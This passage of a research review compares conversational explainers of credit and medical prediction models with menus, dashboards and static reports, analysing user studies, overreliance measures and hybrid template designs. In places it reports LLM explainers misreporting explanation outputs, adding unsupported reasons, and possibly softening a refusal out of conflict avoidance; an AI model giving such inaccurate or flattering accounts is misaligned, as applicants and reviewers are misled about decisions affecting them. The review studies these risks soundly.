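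The paper's tables are also inconsistent. They list an average of 0.60 on the retrained models for the LLM without tools, but its three dataset scores average 0.63. Either way, the score fell from the original 0.74. FAX's lead of 0.04 over the other agents on the retrained models comes from only 36 questions and could easily be chance.

A good score on a well-known credit dataset is therefore weak evidence that an agent explains a bank's own model. The game results are better evidence that verification works, but a game with long-term plans is very different from a loan decision based on three features.

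### What verification costs and requires

FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question in the game, compared with 14,900 for the same workflow without verification and 6,000 for the agent that calls tools freely. Much of the increase is because the software resends the growing conversation to the LLM at every stage. The largest single call used only about 6,100 tokens. A loan model with a few features should need fewer tests than a game, but Kim and colleagues did not report token use for the tabular data.

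The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people understand a model better after reading a verified explanation. All the agents and evaluators used LLMs from the Qwen3 family, with 8 or 32 billion parameters. A stronger LLM might gain less from verification because it writes better drafts, or more because it designs better tests.

The score is also based on a sample of just five edited cases per explanation. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) proposes a more exact reference for models that choose actions in sequence. Model checking calculates the exact probability that such a model reaches a given outcome, and the researchers grade an LLM's explanation against that result. The method needs a complete mathematical description of the environment, which is easier to write for a small simulation than for a population of loan applicants.

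All these tests require permission to run the predictive model on edited cases. A regulator might get that permission, but the applicant can usually test a claim about her refusal only by submitting another application.

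## What happened when users were given one system or the other?

Two experiments gave people either a scripted dialogue or an LLM agent, both using the same explanation methods, and the results seem to conflict. In He et al., people made loan decisions with fallible AI advice, and those with an LLM agent were the worst at sticking to a correct answer when the advice was wrong. In Nguyen et al., people looked up facts about a predictive model and its data, and answered 92.1% of questions correctly with an LLM agent and 59.0% with a grammar-based dialogue.

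### Ten loan decisions with fallible advice

The 306 participants in the loan experiment were recruited online, and most had no background in machine learning. Each played the lender and judged ten applications from a public dataset. They first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy and named the three features that mattered most to them. Then they saw the predictive model's advice and decided again.

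He and colleagues picked the ten applications so that the advice was right for seven and wrong for three. In a pilot without advice, 20 people got about 60% right. The advice was therefore better than most people's own judgement, but not good enough to follow blindly.

Five groups of 61 or 62 people saw the same advice with different explanations:

- The control group received no explanation.
- The dashboard group could open five explanation methods in separate tabs.
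- The menu group used a menu dialogue with the same five methods. It offered three topics (the advice itself, the advice for an edited application, and the general effect of one feature), then the questions under each topic, and returned to the start after every answer.
- The steered menu group used the extended version, which comments on the three features each person had named.
- The agent group typed questions to an LLM agent built on GPT-4, which could call the same five methods. It also displayed five suggested questions in random order.

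Everyone outside the control group had to open at least two explanations for each application before moving on.

### Two ways to rely on advice correctly

Counting how often people agree with the advice does not show whether they were right to agree. He and colleagues therefore used two measures that cover only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right:

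RAIR = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

RSR (relative positive self-reliance) is the share of correct first answers that people kept when the advice was wrong:

RSR = correct answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Suppose the invented loan applicant's file were among the ten, and she was creditworthy but the model advised refusing her. A participant who first approved her and then switched to a refusal would be over-relying on the model, which would lower his RSR. A participant who always followed the advice would have a RAIR of 1, an RSR of 0 and an accuracy of 70%. One who followed the advice whenever it was right and rejected it whenever it was wrong would score 1 on both measures.

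The group averages were:

| | Control | Dashboard | Menu | Steered menu | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, and all of them would have been more accurate if they had accepted every piece of advice. RSR differed a great deal. It was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the control group, and significantly lower in the agent group than in the dashboard group.

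Only the menu group had significantly better RAIR than the control group. That result is tentative because the overall test for RAIR gave p = 0.026, above the study's threshold of 0.0125, which was corrected for testing several hypotheses.

### How much wrong advice each group accepted

RSR leaves out people who made the same mistake as the model from the start. The averages for accuracy and agreement make it possible to include them. If a group ends up agreeing with a share *c* of the correct advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice, then:

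agreement = 0.7c + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

w = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the agent group, this is (0.89 − 0.63 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.93. The results for all groups, which rounding in the published averages could shift by up to two percentage points, are:

| | Control | Dashboard | Menu | Steered menu | LLM agent |
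|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |

Explanations made people accept more advice, both correct and wrong. The increase in correct decisions roughly cancelled the increase in wrong ones, so accuracy hardly changed. Even the control group was poor at telling good advice from bad. The three cases with wrong advice may have been unusually convincing, since He and colleagues chose two of them because the model was highly confident in its mistake.

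Adding an explanation had the largest effect on how often users accepted wrong advice. Moving from no explanation to a dashboard raised acceptance by 15 percentage points, while moving from the menu to the LLM agent raised it by about 6 or 7. Each person received wrong advice in three cases, so the second increase amounts to about one additional wrong decision for every five people.

### Is the agent worse than a menu?

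He and colleagues conclude that the LLM agent amplified overreliance. Their tests support this when the agent group is compared with the control and dashboard groups. But they do not report a significant difference in RSR between the agent group and either menu group, which is the comparison that matters for choosing between a scripted dialogue and an LLM agent.

The menu and agent groups differ in RSR by 0.12. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.24, so the true difference could be anywhere from negligible to as large as the menu group's whole score. RSR is based on at most three cases per person, and it can't be calculated for anyone who got all three wrong at first.

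The agent group also joined the experiment later. Before collecting data, He and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses and methods for only the other four groups, which Aishwarya reported on in 2023. The researchers then recruited 61 more people for the LLM agent as a follow-up. Random assignment balanced the original groups against one another, but not against these later recruits.

The groups also saw different explanations. Over the ten applications, the menu group opened partial dependence plots 13.5 times on average, the steered menu group 14.1 times and the agent group 3.6 times. The agent group used SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries significantly more. Unlike the plots, those three methods concern the application at hand and may make its prediction seem better justified. The fixed order of the menu options may therefore explain part of a difference that seems to come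 from the LLM.

### Did conversation improve understanding or trust?

The loan study's tests give little support to the claim in its abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly across the dashboard and the two menus, and the researchers state that their hypothesis about understanding was not supported.

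They claim partial support for the hypothesis about trust because the two menu groups rated the system as marginally easier to understand and predict than the dashboard group did. Aishwarya, who had analysed the same groups, reports averages of 3.78 and 3.79 out of 5 for the menu groups and 3.67 for the dashboard group, and concludes that the hypothesis was not supported.

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) repeats the stronger claim that the experiment showed the LLM agent increased engagement and perceived trust. The agent group did report the highest engagement, at 3.44 out of 5 compared with 3.33 for the dashboard group, but the difference was not significant. Although the agent group accepted wrong advice most often, its ratings of trust in the system were slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations, again not significantly.

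The groups did differ on one measure of understanding. He and colleagues compared the three features that each person named as most important for a decision with the ranking from SHAP. A person who names the model's top three in the right order gets the highest score, 1. Three features picked at random would score about 0.59 under the usual formula for a top-three list. Aishwarya reports averages of 0.79 for the control group and 0.88 for each of the dashboard and menu groups. The agent group scored significantly lower than the three groups that averaged 0.88, even though its members had looked at SHAP more often than those in the menu groups.

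He and colleagues call this measure objective understanding, but it records what people based their own decisions on. A participant who understood that the model gave credit history the most weight, but disagreed with that weighting, would get a low score. Higher scores correlated with higher overall accuracy (0.33) but lower RSR (−0.30). One would expect this pattern if the score partly measures agreement with the model.

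In another sign of this, Aishwarya found that even before seeing its advice on an application, people in both menu groups agreed with the model more often than the control group did. They had apparently picked up its criteria from earlier explanations. Explanations are usually meant to teach people how a model decides, but someone who adopts the criteria of a model that is wrong in three cases out of ten will repeat some of its mistakes even without seeing its advice.

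### The illusion of explanatory depth and its rivals

To explain the overreliance, He and colleagues suggest an *illusion of explanatory depth*. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced this term in 2002 for people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. For example, people may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to describe it. On this account, a fluent answer from an LLM makes people feel that they understand the model being explained, so they stop questioning that model's advice.

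The experiment did not measure the illusion, because He and colleagues collected ratings only once, at the end. In the standard test, people rate their understanding, write out an explanation and then rate their understanding again. A fall in the rating indicates the illusion.

The paper's main evidence for an illusion of understanding is that people who felt they understood the important features better had lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29). But people who were generally inclined to trust automated systems also rated their own understanding higher and had lower RSR, so a trusting disposition could produce the correlation without any illusion. The agent group also did not rate its explanations as significantly clearer, more complete or more useful than the other groups rated theirs.

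Fatigue is another candidate. The researchers paid £4 for an estimated 30 minutes, plus a bonus of 5p for each correct decision. The agent group took 62 minutes on average, so many of its members were working for about half the intended hourly rate. A tired participant who accepted the advice on the next application risked losing only 5p. Across the five groups, the longer people took, the lower their RSR:

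| | Control | Dashboard | Steered menu | Menu | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 45 | 52 | 62 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

This order does not show that fatigue was the cause, because the more elaborate interfaces also took longer to use. But the applications came in random order, so one could check whether people gave in to wrong advice more often towards the end of the session. The researchers have published their data.

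People may also have treated the agent as a second adviser. The 61 participants sent it 1,946 messages, or about three for each application. Around 40% were the suggested questions, but some of the others asked for the agent's opinion, such as whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. Users can't ask a menu-based system such questions. An agent that had just retrieved the model's prediction could easily repeat it in reply, and the participant might mistake this for a second, independent opinion.

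Finally, GPT-4 may have misreported some of the explanations, as other LLMs did in the narrative studies. He and colleagues measured what participants did, but not whether the agent's answers matched the explanation methods' output, so their results cannot separate the effect of fluent wording from that of wrong content.

### Looking up answers with TalkToModel and SimXAI

Nguyen and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They replaced TalkToModel's conversational layer with SimXAI's LLM and kept its diabetes data, predictive model and explanation methods. Thirty laypeople used both versions in random order.

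With each version, participants worked through nine multiple-choice questions while they chatted with the system. They had to find, for example:

- the highest value of a feature in the dataset
- the value of a feature for a particular patient
- the three most important features for that patient's prediction
- the prediction if the patient's value for one feature were higher or lower.

Some questions were designed to depend on an earlier one. For example, a question about the effect of raising a feature might be followed by one about what would happen "if it" fell to another value, without repeating the feature's name.

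The results strongly favoured the LLM:

| | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Messages per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Minutes of chat | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Preferred by | 5 people | 24 people |

One person had no preference. The gap in accuracy was more than 30 percentage points by either count and was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Participants also rated SimXAI higher for clear communication (4.60 against 3.33 out of 5) and for keeping track of the conversation (4.37 against 3.13). TalkToModel did slightly better on waiting time, but the difference was not significant.

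Participants chose "unable to answer" 24 times with each system, but they gave 100 wrong answers out of 238 with TalkToModel, compared with 19 out of 246 with SimXAI. So when they didn't find the right answer with TalkToModel, they usually chose a wrong one instead of "unable to answer". Some were probably guessing, since the questions were multiple choice. Others may have relied on a response that correctly answered a different question from the one they asked. That kind of error seems to have done more damage in this study than anything the LLM made up.

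Healthcare workers had done far better with TalkToModel in its designers' own study, but they knew the subject and their questions were mostly self-contained. Nguyen and colleagues tested laypeople on questions meant to reveal how well each version handled context, the weakness SimXAI was built to fix. Like Slack and colleagues, they were testing their own system against an older one. Their result is good evidence that an LLM handles follow-up questions better, but the size of the gap depends on how many such questions a test contains.

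The replacement changed both the interpretation of questions and the wording of answers, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to the gain. An LLM that interpreted questions and passed the results to TalkToModel's templates might have achieved most of it.

Participants in the SimXAI study showed that they could find an answer while they were able to ask the system. The paper's title says that SimXAI increases understanding, but the study did not test whether participants could predict the model's behaviour afterwards or would have noticed if the model was wrong.

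### What other comparisons add

Two less direct comparisons fit this division between finding information and judging advice. *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) compared texts written by an LLM with texts generated by rules, without dialogue. Readers of the LLM's texts scored 39.5% higher on a quiz and were 70% more likely to rate the texts highly for their use of background knowledge. The researchers counted that use as a strength, although background knowledge can also lead an LLM to state plausible falsehoods.

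In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), people used AI advice to detect intrusions into drone systems, through either a conversational interface or a dashboard. Those with the conversational interface found it useful and agreed with the advice more often, but their RSR was lower and their decisions were no more accurate. The loan experiment showed the same pattern. Because this study compared a conversational interface with a dashboard, it offers no evidence on whether an LLM agent is riskier than a menu.

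Neither line of evidence should rely on which system people prefer. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants compared explanations of a software agent's behavior and chose the more helpful one. Their preferences did not differ significantly between explanations with and without made-up content, even though they could check the explanations against what the agent did next. The 24 people who preferred SimXAI had good reason to, since it helped them answer more questions, but their preference is weak evidence that its answers were accurate.

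### Why the two experiments disagree

The two main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Loan experiment | SimXAI's user study |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted system | Menu, which cannot misread a question | TalkToModel, which must interpret typed questions |
| LLM | GPT-4 | A model with 8 billion parameters |
| Task | Judge applications with advice that is wrong in three cases out of ten | Look up facts about the data and the predictive model |
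| What counts as correct | The true label in the dataset | What the underlying software returns |
| Accepting what the system reports is | right in seven cases out of ten | right whenever it has run the correct command |
| Participants | A separate group for each system | The same people with both systems |

The results probably differed mainly because the scripted systems were different. TalkToModel often misread follow-up questions, so the LLM had plenty of room to do better. The loan experiment used a menu, which left no questions to misread, so the LLM had no such advantage there and introduced new ways to make errors.

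The tasks also reward different behaviour. SimXAI's study counted whatever the software returned as the correct answer, so a participant who repeated the diabetes model's prediction would have scored a point even if the model had been badly wrong about the patient. In the loan experiment, accepting the output that readily led people to wrong decisions whenever the model was wrong. The two results are compatible, because an LLM agent that makes information easier to get but also makes people less likely to question it would do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second.

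The choice of LLM explains less of the difference between the two studies' results. GPT-4 was by far the larger of the two models, yet the agent that used it did worse against its scripted alternative than the other agent did. A more capable LLM would probably misreport fewer explanations, but neither study suggests that it would make people more critical of the advice it was explaining.

Neither experiment tested the combinations needed to settle the question. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a menu on their look-up questions, and one with buttons for those questions might have matched SimXAI. The experiment by He and colleagues did not include a grammar-based dialogue, so nobody knows whether people who struggle to get an answer become more suspicious of the advice or give up and accept it.

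Each study's results also apply to a different person at the bank. The loan applicant wants to know what her score was and what would have changed it, so she is more like a participant in SimXAI's study. If she types her questions, an LLM agent will probably understand more of them than a grammar-based dialogue would. The employee who reviews her refusal has to decide whether the model was right, as participants in the loan experiment did. An agent that does well in tests with applicants could still make that employee less likely to overturn a wrong refusal.

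## Does a conversation help users more than a static explanation?

Instead of a conversation, the bank could send the loan applicant one page with her SHAP contributions, a counterfactual and answers to common questions. An LLM agent's flexibility is worth its risks only if people learn more from a conversation than from a page like this. Even if they do, a menu with a fixed set of questions might give them most of the benefit.

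A few experiments, most of them small, have addressed this question. Some tested people's understanding, for example by having them predict the model's decisions. Others asked people how well they thought they understood, which is easier but can give a different answer.

### A menu against a report with the same content

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people online and explained to them a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group used a dialogue with a menu of seven question types, with answers generated by LIME, counterfactuals and other methods. The other group received all the explanations at once in a report, in menu order. Neither group used an LLM, so the experiment isolates the effect of choosing questions one at a time.

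Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people by intuition. In a learning phase, they studied the model's predictions and explanations for ten altered cases, and after each one they predicted the outcome for a further variation. Finally, they predicted the model's prediction for each of the original ten people, without help. At the bank, the equivalent would be asking the applicant which other applications the model would approve.

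The two groups started level, but the menu group did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The paper gives no effect size, although its test statistic, U = 998, implies one. There are 53 × 54 = 2,862 ways to pair a member of the menu group with a member of the report group. The report reader had the higher score in the equivalent of 998 pairs, counting each tie as half, so the menu user's share was:

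1 − 998 / 2,862 ≈ 0.65

A menu user would therefore outscore a report reader about 65% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 75%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the difference is about 0.55 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The published p-value matches a one-sided test, meaning a test for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still strong evidence.

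The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the menu's advantage. They also did equally well on the predictions during the learning phase, and the paper does not explain why the advantage appeared only at the end.

A larger concern is that Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or did not finish. They also excluded anyone who justified a final prediction by "work-life balance", a random feature they had added as a check, which had no effect on the model's predictions. This last rule removes people who misunderstood the model, even though the experiment was meant to measure understanding. They do not report how many people were excluded from each group, so the exclusions could have made the menu look better or worse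 than it was.

Within the menu group, people who asked more questions about individual features understood the model better (a correlation of 0.51). This doesn't prove that the questions helped, because more motivated people may have asked more of them. The best performers typically asked for the most important features first and then asked what would happen if one of them changed. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated the answers about changing one feature as the least useful, so a designer who chose menu questions by user ratings might have dropped that question.

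### An LLM assistant against prepared answers

A menu's advantage over a report leaves open whether free conversation would help more. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested this in a pilot with 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions. Participants predicted hourly bike rentals using a model and plots of how each feature affected its predictions. One group could ask an LLM assistant about the plots and the model, while the other had a page of written questions and answers on the topics the assistant was designed to cover.

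The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made noticeable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback. They then lost access to the assistant or the written answers, made predictions for new cases, and answered eight questions about the model's behaviour and eight about where it went wrong. The results were:

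| | LLM assistant | Prepared answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model alone) |
| Correct answers about the model's behaviour | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about the model's errors | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, but this doesn't show that either kind of help worked, because everyone received feedback during practice, most people know that strong wind discourages cycling, and the study had no comparison group without help. Participants still got about two-thirds of the questions about the model's errors wrong.

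The pilot could have missed a substantial effect. Assuming equal group sizes, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, but only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Mindlin and colleagues found. The 95% confidence interval for prediction error runs from about 10 rentals better with the assistant than with the prepared answers to about 15 rentals worse. Participants beat the model by only 21 rentals on average, so a difference at either end of that range would matter.

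Kruschel and colleagues argue that a much larger sample would probably not change the result, because the observed difference was small. But with 42 participants, the real difference could be much larger than the observed one. Participants also made only modest use of the help, so the pilot provides little evidence about people who question an assistant at length. The full study will include a group without assistance.

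### Conversation against rereading

*Conversational Explanations* found a clear advantage for conversation. The experiment gave 60 people without AI expertise explanations that highlighted the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier's prediction. One group discussed an explanation with LLaVA-1.5, an existing chatbot that accepts images. Another used EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained further on conversations about explanations. The control group spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation and its description, so it had no new answers to read.

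To test understanding, the researchers showed people how three classifiers had explained the same predictions and asked which classifier would be most accurate on new images. Participants took this test before and after the session. The table combines the results for four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME:

| Before → after | Rereading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the most accurate classifier | 45% → 47% | 46% → 54% | 46% → 67% |
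| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.2 → 4.1 | 3.9 → 4.7 | 3.9 → 5.2 |
| Trust in the explanations (out of 7) | 4.1 → 4.1 | 4.1 → 4.4 | 4.1 → 5.0 |

The groups improved by significantly different amounts on the test (p = 0.007). EMCEE's users raised their share of correct choices by 21 percentage points. Each group had only 20 people, five per explanation method, so the results for individual methods are much less certain.

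LLaVA-1.5's users gained more than 60% as much as EMCEE's users in self-rated understanding, but less than 40% as much on the test. Annotators judged about 72% of LLaVA-1.5's answers factually correct, compared with 83% of EMCEE's, in a sample of 30 answers from each chatbot. A conversation with a less accurate chatbot can apparently leave people thinking they have learned more than they have, although the groups are too small to establish this.

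The test also rewarded trust in explanations that looked reasonable, because the researchers chose images for which the more accurate classifiers gave the more reasonable explanations. Someone who learned to prefer such explanations would do well on this test but would be misled by a poor classifier whose explanations looked reasonable.

Part of the benefit may have come from information that a static page could also provide. Of the 358 questions participants asked, 87 were general, such as "What is a deep learning model?", and 168 were about the explanation in front of them. A designer could prepare answers to many of these. The other 103 went further, for example by asking what would happen if something covered part of the animal in the picture. Those are much harder to predict, so a fixed list would probably miss many.

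### An LLM assistant against a dashboard

A dashboard is a more demanding comparison than rereading because it lets users inspect several explanations at once. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a dashboard with the Explainability Assistant, an LLM-based system. Both interfaces explained the same decision tree for heart disease with SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries. The assistant uses an LLM to choose the explanation method but presents the results in templated text, so the study doesn't test how well an LLM would word them.

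The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds and excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other misconduct. The remaining five used both interfaces and answered six questions with each. All five correctly reported the prediction for a patient and the effect of changing one feature with both interfaces.

The clearest difference came when participants had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the assistant, four of the five named the feature that SHAP ranked highest for that patient. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across patients overall, and two of them said they were unsure which ranking the question meant. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, while the assistant answered about the patient under discussion. Similarly, a dashboard might lead the loan applicant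 to mistake the bank's most important feature overall for the main reason for her own refusal.

The assistant also led one participant to confuse the predictive model with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the LLM that ran the conversation. Someone who makes this mistake may judge a medical prediction by the reputation of a chatbot that did not make it.

Participants rated the assistant higher for ease of use, clarity and self-reported understanding, by a median of two points out of five on each. Ratings of trust and likely future use were equal at the median. The participant with the most clinical experience rated both interfaces the same on every measure.

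All three participants who gave follow-up interviews wanted a tool that combined conversation with a dashboard, although earlier studies had led the researchers to expect that people without machine learning expertise would prefer conversation. One suggested a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another dashboard elements inside the chat. With only five participants, the study can identify possible problems but can't establish which interface is better. Even if all five had preferred the same one, a standard two-sided test would have given p = 0.06. Like SimXAI's user study, this one tested only whether people could find information while using the system.

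People also saw different strengths in the two interfaces when there was no predictive model to explain. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people, mostly computer science students, made simulated factory decisions with both an LLM agent and a dashboard. The agent gave more direct access to information, while the dashboard remained useful for getting an overview and checking results. The paper also cites a 2003 experiment by Speier and Morris, in which people were more accurate with text queries on simple tasks and with a visual interface on complex ones. An applicant who wants one figure may therefore need a different interface from an employee comparing many applications.

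### Who makes use of the flexibility?

An open text box helps only if people know what to type. In *Show Me How* (2025), Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert gave 34 people an agent, built on GPT-4 Turbo, that turned counterfactuals into advice about lowering a patient's risk of heart disease. The study shows how differently people used the agent. Because all of them used it, the study can't show whether it was better than a static explanation.

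Participants attempted three tasks: identifying the reasons for a predicted risk, finding ways to lower it and testing a specific change. Between 82% and 94% succeeded at each. The 20 people who had used conversational AI before scored about 19% higher on average than the 14 novices (p = 0.006). They also asked more follow-up questions, while novices often just thanked the agent or agreed with it. Thirteen of the experienced users checked the advice against the charts on screen, compared with four of the novices.

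Participants rated their own understanding. The experienced users rated theirs about 11% higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.064). Novices trusted the agent slightly more, but this difference was not significant either. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices relied on the agent too much, but did not measure this.

Suggested questions could help novices get started, but only 4 of the 34 participants clicked on any. Participants in the loan experiment by He and colleagues used them far more, perhaps because they had to open some explanations. The loan applicant doesn't have to open any, and if she has never used a chatbot, she may ask one question, accept the answer and leave. The agent's ability to handle follow-ups would then be of little use to her.

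### How much explanations add to decisions

People who understand a model better do not necessarily make better decisions with it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between two options, such as whether a borrower would repay. AI advice with explanations improved their performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. Most of that gain probably came from the advice, because adding explanations to it improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

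Even this figure may be too high. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation, such as feature attribution or counterfactual, made no significant difference.

An effect of 0.09 means that a person with explanations would outperform a person with advice alone about 52% or 53% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 65% for menu users in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, because the two measure different things. Haag counted correct decisions and left out studies in which people predicted the model's output. Someone who had learned exactly how a model decides would score perfectly on Mindlin and colleagues' test, but could still repeat the model's mistakes.

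The meta-analysis suggests that a conversation is unlikely to improve decisions much more than a static explanation, because adding an explanation barely improved them on average. It did not compare the two formats. Detecting an effect of 0.09 with 80% probability would take about 1,900 people in each group. The loan experiment had about 61 in each group and found no difference in accuracy between the menu, the dashboard and the LLM agent, but it could have missed a small one.

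The results for understanding depend on what the static explanation left out. Conversation did best against rereading, which gave people no answers to their questions. A menu beat a report that contained the same answers, so people may benefit from choosing what to read next even without an LLM. The pilot by Kruschel and colleagues is the only one of these experiments to compare free conversation with prepared answers to likely questions, and it found no advantage for the LLM. This is only weak evidence that the two are equal, but no experiment has yet shown that people understand a predictive model better after a free conversation than after using a good menu.

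## Which parts of an explanation should be fixed, and which can an LLM handle?

A bank can combine a script and an LLM agent in the same conversation. In the user studies, LLMs' clearest advantage was in understanding typed follow-up questions, but in the narrative experiments they made mistakes that a correct template cannot make. It is therefore sensible to let an LLM interpret what the applicant types, and to fix the parts of the answer that the bank would have to defend: the decision, the figures and their directions, the order of importance, and any condition attached to a counterfactual.

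Five mixed designs divide the work differently. All of them accept typed questions, so none can identify what the user meant as reliably as a menu can. The last column shows what else each design gives up.

| Design | Interprets the question | Picks the method | Words the answer | Guarantee kept | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM interprets, templates answer | LLM | LLM, from a fixed list | Templates | The answer repeats the method's output | Only certainty about the question |
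| Script selects, LLM rewords | Classifier | Script | Templates, then an LLM | Each listed question leads to a known method | The answer repeats the output |
| LLM writes around inserted text | LLM | LLM or script | LLM, with results inserted by code | The inserted results are correct | The rest of the answer is supported |
| Agent tests its claims first | LLM | LLM | LLM, after the tests | Test results come from the predictive model | The final text contains only tested claims |
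| User retries until satisfied | LLM | LLM, and the user can edit the choice | LLM | The user can see which functions ran | The answer repeats the output |

### An LLM interprets and templates answer

TalkToModel and the Explainability Assistant for heart disease both have this design. Researchers tested both with people, although only five used the Explainability Assistant. Nguyen and colleagues built SimXAI to replace such systems, but they blame the older systems' weaknesses on rigid control logic and credit those systems' templates with keeping answers faithful. This supports replacing the part that interprets questions and keeping the templates.

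Suppose the loan applicant types, "So was it my pay, or what?" The LLM has to work out that "pay" means income and that she is asking about the refusal. It selects SHAP, and a template prints the result:

> You asked whether income lowered your score. Income raised your score by 0.06. The factors that lowered it were credit history (by 0.21) and loan amount (by 0.09). These figures compare your application with the average one.

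The LLM wrote none of this text and only filled the slot for the feature she asked about. The first sentence lets her check that selection. If the LLM had matched "pay" to repayments and selected credit history, she could notice and rephrase. However, the answer is stiff, and it exists only because a designer expected people to ask whether a particular feature counted against them.

### A script selects and an LLM rewords

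The 2024 version of XAgent works the other way round. Its classifier and script choose the explanation method and put the output into a template, which Llama 2 then rewrites. Nguyen and colleagues instruct the LLM to improve the language without adding or omitting information, and to leave anything in square brackets unchanged.

The LLM may not follow these instructions, and the paper describes no software that compares the two versions. In its screenshots, lists of permitted values are sometimes in square brackets and sometimes in parentheses. This change is harmless, but it suggests that the prompt did not fully control the text, and if the LLM had reversed a sign, that error would have reached the user too.

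XAgent leaves one type of question entirely to the LLM. When a user asks what a term means, Llama 2 answers from its own knowledge, and the researchers state that they prefer an inaccurate answer to none. The applicant could therefore get a definition of "credit history" that differs from the one in the bank's model. A bank could avoid this with a short glossary. Nguyen and colleagues call the system ready for deployment but report no user study or error rate.

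*LLMs for XAI* (2024) also fixes the method but uses no template. The LLM receives each feature's name, value, SHAP contribution and average value, and turns them into a narrative. One of the proposed quality measures, context-awareness, is whether the LLM adds information beyond the original explanation. Such additions can help a reader who doesn't know why a feature matters, but they can also include reasons that SHAP never returned.

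Keeping the template lets software compare the reworded answer with it. If a figure, direction or rank has changed, the bank can show the template instead. The comparison may need an LLM to read the new wording, so it will miss some errors.

### An LLM writes around text inserted by code

In this design, the LLM writes sentences with slots, and code fills the slots afterwards. For the question about pay, the LLM could write:

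> No, your pay helped. It {effect of income}. The biggest factor against you was {factor 1}, which {effect of factor 1}, followed by {factor 2}, which {effect of factor 2}.

The applicant would then read:

> No, your pay raised your score by 0.06. Your credit history lowered it the most, by 0.21, followed by the loan amount, which lowered it by 0.09.

This answers her question more directly than the template did. Its safety depends on how much text the code inserts. If the code supplied only the numbers, the LLM could write "Your income lowered your score by" and the code would add 0.06, making a false sentence with the correct number. Having the code insert the whole phrase "raised your score by 0.06" prevents that error. The LLM could still open with "Yes, your pay was the problem", but the next sentence would contradict it, so the applicant or an automatic check could detect the mistake.

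Software can also reject a draft that contains digits outside the slots or names a feature the model doesn't use. It has more trouble with a sentence such as "Lenders worry about people with a history like yours", which does neither. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* (Cano Cordoba, 2026) lists conflict avoidance, hallucination and oversimplification among the risks of using LLMs to explain decisions. An LLM that avoids conflict might tell the applicant she "came very close" when her score was 0.38. The bank should therefore fix the statement of the refusal as well as the reasons for it.

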